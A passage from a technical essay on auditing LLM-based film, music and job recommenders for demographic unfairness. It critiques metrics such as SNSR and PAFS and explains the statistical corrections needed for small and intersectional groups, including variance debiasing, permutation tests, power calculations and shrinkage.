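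In either version, users who get no correct titles in either list pull their group's average towards 0. A low average can therefore mean that the label changed which correct titles people got, or that the model recommended few correct titles to them with or without it. A model that recommended nothing correct to anybody would have an SNSR of 0, which is the score for perfect fairness.

### Smaller gaps on a smaller scale

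Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that preference match shows less unfairness than list similarity. They write that its SNSR and SNSV are consistently 3 to 10 times lower. But the scores themselves are also about a tenth as large, so the gaps could shrink tenfold without any group catching up. These are the results for films with top-rated profiles, with each SNSR also given as a percentage of the average score across groups:

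| Groups | List similarity, average | SNSR | SNSR / average | Preference match, average | SNSR | SNSR / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.644 | 0.064 | 10% | 0.061 | 0.015 | 25% |
| Age | 0.630 | 0.079 | 13% | 0.070 | 0.044 | 63% |
| Sex and age | 0.534 | 0.129 | 24% | 0.065 | 0.094 | 144% |

Preference match has a smaller absolute gap than list similarity in every row, but a larger relative gap. For the six combined groups, the highest list similarity is 1.3 times the lowest, while the highest preference match is 8.5 times the lowest.

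The claim also fails on absolute gaps. The three pairs of SNSV figures that Deldjoo and Di Noia offer as examples differ by factors of 4.2, 2.1 and 1.6. With random profiles, SNSR for sex is 21 times higher on preference match (0.0210) than on list similarity (0.0010). They mention this exception but argue that preference match still reduces bias because it follows users' real tastes, which assumes what the scores are supposed to test.

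The relative gaps are also unreliable, because the averages are so close to zero. If the program divided by list length, the highest score (0.106, for female teens) represents about seven correct titles that appeared in both lists, across seven girls. The lowest (0.0125, for adult women) represents one such title across eight women. One more would double the women's score and cut the ratio between the two scores from 8.5 to about 4. An auditor should therefore report the absolute gap, the relative gap and the number of titles behind them.

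Which group is worst off also depends on the outcome used. Male teens have the lowest list similarity of the six groups but the second-highest preference match.

A similar doubt applies to Deldjoo and Di Noia's comparison of models. They report that GPT-4o mini was generally fairer than GPT-3.5 on preference match, though it looked less fair on list similarity. A lower SNSR could come from more equal treatment or from fewer correct titles for everyone, so the comparison also needs each model's average score.

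### Stating the reference and the benefit

Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness in Large Language Model*, argue that conclusions about fairness are arbitrary unless the auditor states what the list is compared with and what benefit it should bring. They write the comparison as a signed difference, where $B$ is a benefit such as the hit rate or ranking quality:

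$$\Delta B = B(\text{list under test}) - B(\text{reference})$$

An auditor can make three comparisons. The first is between the list a user gets when the prompt states their own attribute and the neutral list, which they get when the prompt leaves it out. The second gives every user the same label, as in a crossed design, and compares the result with the neutral list. The third uses only neutral lists and compares the benefits to each group with a target, such as equal benefits for women and men.

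This repairs the main faults of preference match. With NDCG as the benefit, Dana's $\Delta B$ is about +0.20, which correctly indicates an improvement. With hit rate as the benefit, $\Delta B$ would be 0 for two equally accurate lists with different correct titles, and for two lists with no correct titles. Assigning false attributes is also useful because it shows how a man's recommendations change when a service wrongly guesses that he is a woman.

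To compare groups, Deldjoo and Nazary subtract one group's $\Delta B$ from the other's. In their example, stating sex raises the benefit by 0.12 for men and lowers it by 0.15 for women, a gap of 0.27. The gap alone can hide a shared loss, since it would be 0 if both groups lost 0.15. In one of their film tests, the benefit fell by 0.022 for men and 0.048 for women, but the gap of 0.025 doesn't show that both groups lost benefit. A report should therefore include each group's $\Delta B$ as well as the gap.

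Their scheme for grading the gaps is less convincing. It rates a small gap as "safe" if the p-value is above 0.05 and any gap as a "significant issue" if the p-value is below 0.05. With only 80 users, as in their experiment, a real gap could easily be rated safe, while in a very large sample a trivial one would get the worst rating. The direction of their one significant age result also needs checking, because they write that it favoured older users, but the printed differences (0 for young and −0.055 for old) point the other way.

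The framework does not specify which reference is right. The answer depends on whether the complaint is about what happens to people who state an attribute or about what everyone gets by default.

### Adding personality

Recent audits have extended the dispute to personality, which the law does not protect but which may affect what people want to watch. In FairEval, Sah and colleagues treat uniformity as fairness. Their Personality-Aware Fairness Score (PAFS) compares the neutral list with a list for each personality and calculates how far the similarities are from their mean:

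$$\text{PAFS} = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\text{sim}(p) - \overline{\text{sim}}\right|$$

The reported PAFS scores reach 0.9969 for ChatGPT 4o and 0.9997 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because similarities lie between 0 and 1, PAFS can't fall below 0.5, so these scores are less impressive than they sound. Even the similarities for different races in FaiRLLM's film test, one of its most unequal results, would score at least 0.93. Like SNSR, PAFS would be perfect if every personality prompt replaced the entire list.

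The 2026 follow-up by Sah and colleagues shows how little PAFS distinguishes between attributes. On Gemini's music lists, SNSR based on Jaccard similarity ranges from 0.011 for physique to 0.348 for religion, while the equivalent PAFS figures are 0.027 and 0.028. In the film results, all 32 figures for PRAG and a related ranking measure are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 for ChatGPT recommending music. This is presumably a copying error, and the figures should not count as evidence about Gemini.

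Sah's *PerFairX*, a 2025 audit of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, gives higher scores to recommendation lists that differ according to the user's personality. When prompts for film recommendations included the user's personality, DeepSeek's fit to the user's traits rose from 0.28 to 0.85 out of 1, but the gap between demographic groups in the chance of a recommendation also rose, from 0.24 to 0.73. Sah concludes that personalisation and demographic fairness conflict.

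The evidence for that trade-off is thin. ChatGPT's demographic gap widened from 0.68 to 0.83 while its fit slipped from 0.75 to 0.74, so the loss of equality brought no better fit. A second measure of fit, based on genres, fell for both models. The study used only five user profiles for films and five for music, and inferred personality from the genres people watched or played, for example by linking romance with agreeableness. The changes also can't be attributed to personality alone. The neutral prompt asked for popular films for a general audience and contained no user history, and one personality prompt described "a soft-spoken, creative young woman", which also specified sex and age.

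A better test would keep the history, sex and age fixed, add the personality each user reported in a questionnaire, and measure the signed change in accuracy for each intersectional group.

### Which harm each outcome detects

What an auditor should measure first depends on what users stand to lose:

| Outcome | Harm in films and music | Harm in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The list changes more for one group | The model replaces a person's choices with a stereotype | People with the same experience see different openings |
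| The list stops matching the user's tastes | Mentioning sex or age leads to suggestions the user doesn't want | Mentioning sex or age leads to jobs that ignore the user's skills or aims |
| Neutral lists are less accurate for one group | Some subscribers get a worse service for the same price | Some job seekers spend longer finding suitable work |

For films and music, accuracy is the most useful guide to worse treatment. People usually know whether they enjoyed a film, and a bad suggestion wastes an evening at most. The main results should be each group's accuracy with the neutral prompt and the signed change in accuracy when the prompt states an attribute. List similarity is an easy way to find cases worth examining, but a low score shouldn't count as harm unless accuracy falls or the range of genres narrows.

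For jobs, past behaviour is a less reliable standard. A woman with an engineering degree may have applied mainly for assistant roles because employers or earlier recommenders rarely offered her anything else. If a model recommends more assistant roles to her, the hit rate and preference match can both be high. An auditor can detect the problem by giving the model the same work history twice, once with "woman" and once with "man", and comparing the recommended openings. The comparison should include pay and seniority, because two lists of ten can share eight jobs and still differ in the two that pay best.

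## Why measured gaps grow when users are split into more groups

Auditors average their chosen outcome within each group, then reduce those averages to a single number, usually SNSR. That number tends to be larger for six groups than for two, even if the model treats everyone alike. Deldjoo and Di Noia report that intersectional attributes "amplify fairness gaps", but judging that claim requires knowing how much the number would have grown from the split alone. Some of that growth is arithmetic and would appear even with perfect data, and some is due to chance.

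### Splitting the same scores

Suppose every user has one score, and the auditor groups the users first by sex and then by sex and age. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be the averages for teenage, young and adult women, and let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the share of women in each age band. The average for all women is then:

$$m = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + w_3 m_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Each sex's average must lie between the scores of its highest- and lowest-scoring age bands, as in the proof that Foulds and colleagues give for $\epsilon$. So at least one age band of the higher-scoring sex scores at or above that sex's average, and at least one band of the lower-scoring sex scores at or below its average. SNSR therefore can't fall when the auditor splits the groups.

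Here is a case with 150 invented users:

| | Teens | Young adults | Adults | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 (5 users) | 0.50 (10 users) | 0.375 (60 users) | 0.40 (75 users) |
| Men | 0.50 (5 users) | 0.50 (10 users) | 0.625 (60 users) | 0.60 (75 users) |

SNSR is 0.20 when users are split by sex and 0.25 when they are split by both sex and age into six groups. The younger users had pulled the averages for both sexes towards the middle, and splitting by age puts them in separate groups.

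In this example the wider gap is informative, because adult women do score lower than women as a whole. But the proof holds for any characteristic, including irrelevant ones. If the auditor split each sex by the last digit of the users' phone numbers, SNSR still couldn't fall. If the splitting continued until every group contained one user, SNSR would be the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the sample.

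The variance between groups behaves the same way if the auditor weights each group by its share of users. With $\mu$ for the overall average, $g$ for sex and $h$ for age band:

$$\sum_{g,h} w_{gh}(m_{gh}-\mu)^2 = \sum_g w_g (m_g-\mu)^2 + \sum_{g,h} w_{gh}(m_{gh}-m_g)^2$$

The left side is the variance across the six groups. The first term on the right is the variance between the sexes, and the second is the variance between age bands within each sex. The second term is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and splitting can't lower the total. In the table, the variance rises from 0.0100 to 0.0125.

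SNSV can fall, because it gives every group the same weight. In the table it drops from 0.10 to 0.072. The four groups at 0.50 contain a fifth of the users, but they supply four of the six values used to compute SNSV. If all six groups were the same size, SNSV would be the square root of the weighted variance and couldn't fall.

The proof applies only when both groupings use the same scores and one subdivides the other. It does not establish whether the gap is larger for sex or for age, since neither grouping subdivides the other. It also does not cover CFaiRLLM's comparison, which used different recommendation lists for each grouping.

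### What chance adds

Even if the model serves every group equally well, so that the group averages would be identical with unlimited users, they will differ a little in a real sample because some groups happen to contain users with higher scores. SNSR compares the highest group average with the lowest, and an extreme average is more likely when there are more groups.

Factory inspectors have long needed to know the size of this effect, because they monitor production by the range of small samples. If $k$ averages vary around the same value with the same standard error, their expected range is that standard error times a constant, $d_2(k)$. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives the constant as 1.128 for two averages, 1.693 for three and 2.534 for six. Dividing a fixed number of users into more groups also makes each average less precise. With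 $n$ users in $k$ equal groups and a standard deviation of $s$ across users:

$$\text{expected SNSR} = d_2(k) \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n/k}}$$

The next table applies this formula to 150 users, the number in each CFaiRLLM dataset, with an assumed $s$ of 0.25. It is an original calculation, not a published result.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per group | 75 | 50 | 25 |
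| Standard error of each average | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Expected SNSR | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.127 |
| SNSR that one audit in twenty would exceed | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.202 |
| Expected SNSV | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.043 |

An audit of an unbiased model would thus report an average SNSR of 0.127 for six groups, nearly four times the figure for two. Comparing six averages instead of two multiplies the expected range by 2.25, and making each group a third of the size multiplies it by another 1.73. SNSV also rises on average by chance, although splitting can lower it on a particular set of scores.

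The calculation assumes that the group averages follow a normal distribution, that users are independent, and that all groups have the same size and spread of scores. The value of 0.25 is only a plausible guess, and halving it would halve every figure below the first row. The problem is worse for very small groups, because the average for a group of eight has a standard error of 0.088, compared with 0.050 for a group of 25. Normality is doubtful for preference match, on which many users score 0, and a non-normal distribution would change the constants.

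Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that the expected range across groups can't fall as the number of groups rises, whatever the distribution, because adding a value to a set never shrinks its range. Their benchmark asks LLM agents to make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients, and varies only a name that suggests one of six combinations of race and gender. An earlier draft mistakenly compared the range across the six names with the difference between two runs on identical input. The team took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity, but the expected ratio with no disparity is 2.25. The published version compares the six-name range with the range of six draws from the noise in repeated runs.

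In that benchmark every profile appears with all six names, so the groups don't shrink as the number of names grows. Group size also stays fixed in FaiRLLM, because Zhang and colleagues paired each attribute value with the same 500 singers or directors. With an $s$ of 0.25, chance would produce an average SNSR of at most about 0.013 for an attribute with two values and 0.023 for one with four. Using the same singers or directors for every value would reduce both figures further.

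When the groups shrink, the measured gap keeps growing as users are split further. The constant rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, according to *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025), and is only 3.931 for 25 groups. But dividing 150 users into 25 groups leaves six in each, and the expected SNSR is then 0.40.

### Correcting the variance

Other measures of group differences resemble SNSR in this respect. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six, including the highest group average minus the lowest, and found that all six overestimate the true differences on average. For the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the groups from their mean, the proof uses Jensen's inequality. If a group's true distance from the mean is zero, some samples will place it above the mean and others below. Over many samples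 the signed errors cancel out, but the average distance stays above zero because a distance is never negative.

Lum and colleagues tested the range only by simulation, but a short argument proves the result for it too. The highest observed average is never lower than the observed average of the truly best-off group, so its expected value is at least that group's true average. By the same reasoning, the expected value of the lowest observed average is at most the true average of the worst-off group. On average, the observed range is therefore at least as wide as the true range, and usually wider.

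In the simulation, they divided 5,000 invented people into 5 to 150 equal groups and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The overestimate grew with the number of groups for all six summaries, though they add that a few groups of very uneven size may produce more bias than many equal ones. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model treats people less equally by language than by age because there are more languages than age bands. A slide in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the same warning, that biased summaries "cannot be compared fairly across different grouping methods".

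For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the overestimate. Let $V$ be the variance of the $K$ group averages, calculated with the usual divisor of $K-1$, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard error of group $k$'s average. Then:

$$E[V_{\text{observed}}] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

If every group in the simulation had a true accuracy of 0.9, the excess would be 0.00009 for 5 groups and about 0.0027 for 150, which is thirty times as much. Because the excess is known, the auditor can subtract an estimate of it:

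$$\hat{V} = \max\left(0,\; V_{\text{observed}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2\right)$$

The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine results from several studies have used it for decades.

Suppose an audit has 25 users in each of six groups, again with a standard deviation of 0.25 across users. The averages are 0.54, 0.49 and 0.59 for teenage, young and adult women, and 0.69, 0.64 and 0.59 for men in the same age groups. The observed variance of these averages is 0.0050. The squared standard error of each average is $0.25^2/25 = 0.0025$, so noise accounts for half of the observed variance, and the corrected variance is 0.0025.

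Comparing the six-group result with the two-group one requires one more adjustment. Women average 0.54 and men 0.64, which gives an observed variance of 0.0050 and a corrected one of 0.0042. This is larger than the corrected variance for six groups, but only because dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ doubles the variance for two groups and raises it by just a fifth for six. An auditor can avoid this by dividing by $K$, as SNSV does, and subtracting $(K-1)/K$ times the average squared standard error. The corrected variance is then 0.0021 for both groupings, equivalent to an SNSV of 0.046, even though SNSR doubles from 0.10 for the two sexes to 0.20 for the six groups.

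With so few groups, the corrected variance is imprecise. Even if there were no true differences, an observed variance of 0.0050 or more would occur in about one audit in thirteen. Replacing negative estimates with 0 also brings back some of the upward bias, about a quarter of the original overestimate for six equal groups with no true differences.

### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

Auditors often measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of users from each group, with replacement, so some users appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the summary score, repeat both steps many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A sound 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of audits.

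Lum and colleagues tested this with 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. In the equal-performance settings, every group had a true accuracy of 0.8, so the true variance was 0. In the unequal settings, accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true variance.

| True accuracy | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
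| Equal | 50 each | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | 10 to 90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | 50 each | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The uncorrected interval failed when the groups were equal because a variance is above 0 unless all the averages are identical, so the interval will almost never reach 0. The same is true of SNSR. A bootstrap interval for SNSR that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of unfairness, since it would exclude zero for a perfectly fair model too.

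The corrected bootstrap also fails, because it removes only one of two rounds of sampling noise. The observed group averages already differ from the true ones by chance, and resampling from them adds a second round of noise. With a true accuracy of 0.8 and 50 people per group, each round adds about 0.0032 to the variance between groups. The uncorrected bootstrap results therefore centre on about 0.0063 and the corrected ones on about 0.0031. With 100 groups, the results vary so little around these centres that the interval never reaches the true value of 0.

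To derive the double correction, Lum and colleagues add the two sources of noise. For a group of $n$ people with a true accuracy of $p$, the variance of a bootstrap average is:

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{n} - \frac{p(1-p)}{n^2}$$

The program estimates this quantity for each group in each bootstrap sample and subtracts the average from the variance. This formula applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a list contains a correct title. For a score such as list similarity, the same argument gives $(2 - 1/n)\,s^2/n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across users.

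The coverage of over 99% is higher than intended, presumably because the true variance is 0, the lowest possible value, so the interval can miss it only by being too high. These simulations all used 100 groups, and coverage may not be as good for an auditor with six groups.

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a program on 1994 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured how often it correctly identified the people who did. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included 0 for both. The oldest age band made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, not all of whom would have earned enough to be included in the measure. When an interval includes 0, the data are insufficient to tell whether the program was fair.

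Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, found the same problem in datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. When they crossed just two attributes, existing methods reported unfairness that was not statistically significant. They call this a "resolution limit" of intersectionality.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a different summary score. It compares each group with everyone else, counts only the part of the difference that exceeds the margin of error, and averages the results over all groups. This prevents noise from being counted as bias, but it can hide real bias in small groups. Suppose a group scores 0.15 lower than the other users in a sample of 150, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the group has 25 members, the margin of error is 0.11 and the score counts the remaining 0.04. If it has ten, the margin is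 0.16 and the score counts none of the difference. The score can therefore improve just because someone has dropped data about a group, which Himmelreich and colleagues argue should never happen with a fairness measure.

### Comparing a two-group score with a six-group score

For this comparison, the auditor should hold constant the users, the lists, the outcome measure and the way the summary weights the groups. Both scores should therefore come from a single prompt, such as the one that states sex and age.

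Splitting the same users into more groups makes the groups smaller on average. The auditor could match the size of the six groups by drawing 25 women and 25 men at random for the two-group score, but the expected SNSR from chance would still be 0.056 for two groups and 0.127 for six, because the number of groups still differs. Drawing the smaller sample would also discard most of the data.

A better method is to estimate what SNSR would be if the auditor split each sex into random age groups. The auditor keeps each user's score and sex, shuffles the age labels separately among women and men, and recalculates SNSR for the six groups. This preserves the group sizes and the gap between the sexes but breaks any link between age and score. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times shows how large SNSR tends to be from the split alone. In the example where SNSR doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, shuffled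 labels would give about 0.18 on average, so only about 0.02 of the increase is beyond what the split alone would produce. If many shuffles reach 0.20 or more, the audit has no good evidence that the finer groups differ beyond the gap between the sexes. If very few do, age matters within at least one sex, but the auditor still needs the interaction contrast to tell whether it matters differently for women and men.

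In a crossed design, where every user's history appears with every label, the auditor should shuffle the labels within each user, much as Morla and colleagues do within each profile. The auditor has to average the scores for each label first and then take the range across labels. Morla and colleagues point out that if the auditor instead calculates each user's range and averages those ranges, the test will find nothing however biased the model is, because shuffling a user's labels doesn't change that user's highest or lowest score.

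Shuffling requires the individual scores, which few audits publish. But if an audit reports the number of users and the standard deviation of scores in each group, a reader can still estimate how large a six-group SNSR chance alone would produce.

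## Measuring small groups

These corrections keep an auditor from mistaking chance for bias, but they can't help the auditor detect a real difference in a group with too few members. That problem is easiest to deal with before the audit starts.

### How many users an audit needs

The auditor first chooses the smallest difference worth finding, $\delta$, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. With $s$ for the standard deviation across users, comparing two group averages requires this many users in each group:

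$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If $s$ is 0.25 and $\delta$ is 0.10, each group needs about 98 users. An interaction contrast combines four averages, each with its own error, so the 2 becomes a 4:

$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

That gives about 196 users in each of four groups, or 784 in total, compared with 196 in total for the simple difference. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. If being young lowers the metric by 0.10 for women and 0.05 for men, the interaction is 0.05, and detecting it takes about 3,100 users.

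An auditor whose dataset is already fixed can turn the formula around. For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ users, the smallest difference with 80% power is:

$$\delta = 2.8\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

A comparison of two groups of 25 users can reliably detect a difference of about 0.20. In a sample of 150, comparing a group of eight with the other 142 users can detect a difference of about 0.25.

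Small samples also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. With 25 users per group, a true difference of 0.10 has only a 29% chance of being significant. The observed difference must be at least 0.139 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by at least 39%.

The same pattern appears in clinical AI. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two clinical models across patient groups and reports that statistical power fell sharply as the groups became more specific.

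A study needs far fewer users if it tests each user under every label. If a user's scores under different labels have a correlation of 0.5, about 49 users in total are enough for the simple difference and about 98 for the interaction. However, this design measures only the model's response to labels.

Extra prompts for the same users are a poor substitute for extra users. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five commercial speech recognition systems' transcriptions of 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When the team treated every clip as independent, they found evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). When they averaged each speaker's clips first, race and gender still had separate effects, but there was no longer evidence of an interaction.

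### Intervals for few users and many zeros

The easiest fix is to use a better confidence interval. Suppose none of the eight adult women in an audit gets a correct title. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, but the estimated standard error for 0 out of 8 is 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, runs from 0% to 32%. The Wilson interval assumes the users are independent.

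Average scores have a related problem, because eight users are too few to estimate a group's standard deviation well. Herlihy and colleagues pooled the variance across groups, so that a group's standard error depends only on its size. In their tests on hospital data, confidence intervals built this way contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals based on each group's own variance missed it too often. Pooling fails if the groups' true variances differ. On preference match, for example, a group in which almost everyone scores 0 has much lower variance than the others. In that case, the auditor can report the share of users who score above 0 and the average score among those users.

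For yes-or-no outcomes, Ferrara and colleagues sort people into four cells, by outcome and by whether they belong to the group. If every cell contains at least 30 people, they use the normal approximation. Otherwise they use a Bayesian estimate, in effect adding one imaginary person to each cell, simulating many plausible sets of rates and reporting the middle 95% of the differences.

They also calculated when a group is too small to show a disadvantage at all. If 30% of the population gets the bad outcome, at least six members of a group of ten must get it to show a disadvantage. If half the population gets it, at least nine of the ten must. If 90% does, the group needs at least 35 members, even if every member gets the bad outcome. LLM recommenders can be close to this last case, since about 88% of users in the experiment by Goksu and colleagues got a list without the held-out film. An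 auditor of such a system can't use the hit rate to show that a group of eight gets worse lists than everyone else, however bad those lists are. Holding out more films per user would raise the hit rate and make smaller groups testable.

### Shuffling labels and correcting for many comparisons

The label shuffling already described for SNSR is a permutation test, which doesn't require scores to follow a normal distribution. It also works for the difference between one group's average and everyone else's. If $b$ of 9,999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

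$$p = \frac{b + 1}{10{,}000}$$

The permutation test assumes that group labels would be interchangeable if the groups were treated alike. This assumption fails if a small group is more varied than the rest, and the test can then find a difference in averages too often. Differences in history length can also distort the result. If women in the sample have rated fewer films, for example, the auditor can account for this by shuffling labels only among users with similar numbers of ratings.

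Shuffling every label tests for any difference, including one due to sex or age alone. To test for an interaction, the auditor can subtract the score predicted from the separate effects of sex and age and shuffle what remains. This test is approximate because the prediction is an estimate.

Six groups form 15 pairs. Even if the model treats all six alike, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one pair will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a pair's p-value must be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power then takes about 178 users per group instead of 98.

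Other corrections are less strict. Suppose an auditor compares each of six groups with everyone else and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035, 0.30 and 0.70. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, and flags one group. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/6, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/6 and so on, then flags every group up to the last one that passes, which here gives three. It controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, whereas Bonferroni controls the chance of any false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg seems better for a first screening that leads to further checks, but a public accusation calls for a stricter method.

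The auditor can also build the correction into the permutation test by recording the largest standardised group difference in each shuffle. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method accounts for the overlap between comparisons, which the Bonferroni correction does not.

Every correction for multiple testing depends on counting all the tests that were run. An audit with three sampling rules, two outcome scores and two models has 12 versions of each comparison. If the auditor names one main comparison in advance, that comparison needs no correction.

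### Finding more users or merging groups

None of these tests adds information about a small group, so the next step is to look for more members. CFaiRLLM used 150 of the 6,040 users in its film dataset, which suggests that at least some of its groups could have been larger. An auditor can sample equal numbers from each intersectional group, then weight the groups by their real shares to calculate an overall average. This works only if the dataset has enough people in each group. If the auditor adds teenagers from another service, their histories may differ for reasons unrelated to age.

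Merging categories is easier but assumes that the merged groups get similar treatment. Suppose a group of eight users is merged with a group of 24. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error falls from 0.088 to 0.044, but as an estimate for the eight users, the merged average is biased by three quarters of the true difference between the groups. Merging therefore makes the estimate for those users more accurate if the difference is below about 0.10 and less accurate if it is larger. The auditor doesn't know the true difference, so can't tell whether merging helps.

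*Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) shows a way to check the effect of merging groups when the data allow it. The study estimated scores for 19 subgroups of Asian students in introductory physics and measured how far those estimates were, on average, from the estimate for a single pan-Asian category.

### Shrinkage on one small group

Shrinkage is a compromise between keeping a group separate and merging it. It pulls the group's average towards a prediction from larger groups, and pulls harder when the group's own data are weak. Herlihy and colleagues derive the standard formula, in which $Z$ is the group's observed average, $\mu$ the prediction, $\sigma^2$ the squared standard error of $Z$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of true group averages around their predictions:

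$$\hat{\mu} = \mu + w\,(Z - \mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

In their version, $\mu$ is a single average for all groups. An auditor can replace it with the score predicted from a group's sex and age.

Suppose eight teenage women average 0.30 for list similarity, while their sex and age predict 0.48. The standard deviation across users is 0.25, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25^2/8 = 0.0078$. If true averages typically differ from their predictions by 0.05, then $\tau^2 = 0.0025$ and:

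$$w = \frac{0.0025}{0.0025 + 0.0078} = 0.24, \qquad \hat{\mu} = 0.48 + 0.24 \times (0.30 - 0.48) = 0.44$$

The estimate keeps about a quarter of the observed shortfall. Its squared standard error is $w\sigma^2$, which gives a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 0.13 to 0.47 from the eight users alone. The table shows results for other group sizes and another value of $\tau$, with the observed average still at 0.30.

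| Users in the group | Estimate if $\tau$ = 0.05 | Estimate if $\tau$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The choice of $\tau$ matters most for the smallest groups. The auditor can estimate $\tau^2$ by applying the variance correction from Lum and colleagues to the groups' departures from their predictions. But with two sexes and three age bands, fitting the separate effects leaves only two independent pieces of information about the interaction, so the estimate is close to guesswork. If the estimate is 0, shrinkage removes the interaction entirely. A small audit should therefore show results for several plausible values of $\tau$.

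### Models that share information between groups

More elaborate methods estimate the predictions and the amount of shrinkage together. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to $\epsilon$, the logarithm of the largest ratio between group rates. In its census data, the smallest group had 9,216 people after dividing the data by gender, 963 after adding nationality, and five after adding race. A group that small may have no positive outcomes, which makes $\epsilon$ infinite.

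Their main proposal is a hierarchical logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression predicts a group's rate from its separate attributes, and the hierarchical version lets each group depart from that prediction as far as its data justify. To test it, they estimated $\epsilon$ from 1% of each dataset and measured how far each estimate was from a value based on the full dataset.

| Method | Average error in $\epsilon$, census | Average error in $\epsilon$, COMPAS |
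|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Observed rates, smoothed with small added counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |

On the census data, estimates from observed rates misjudge the ratio between groups by a factor of about eight, and the hierarchical model reduces that to 1.4. This is a large gain, though the errors were measured against the median of all the competing models' full-data estimates, which isn't an independent standard. In some cases, Bayesian estimation increased the error in $\epsilon$. This happened for a neural network on both datasets and for a simpler model, naive Bayes, on COMPAS.

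The team got better results by averaging the simulated rates for each group before calculating $\epsilon$. Calculating $\epsilon$ for each simulation and taking the median sometimes gave a result far from the truth, presumably because $\epsilon$ depends on the most extreme groups and so picks up the noise in every simulation. Even in this study, the team merged Native American people with "other" because both categories were small. They acknowledge that keeping the categories separate would probably have made their methods look better.

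Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, works for averages as well as rates. It fits group scores using indicators for each attribute value, an indicator for every intersectional group, and other relevant facts, such as a patient's number of diagnoses. With $\phi_a$ for the features of group $a$ and $\theta$ for their coefficients, it minimises:

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi_a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

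The first term rewards a close fit, especially for groups with precise averages. The second penalises large coefficients. If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimates equal the observed group averages, and if $\lambda$ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The team chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

The test of structured regression used samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, drawn from 73,988 records that served as the ground truth. Race, age and gender formed 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients. Over 20 samples and six performance measures, structured regression was much more accurate than separate group averages, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer, and simple shrinkage was about as accurate as structured regression. The confidence intervals improved less, and were up to 20% narrower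 than the standard ones, about the gain from 56% more data.

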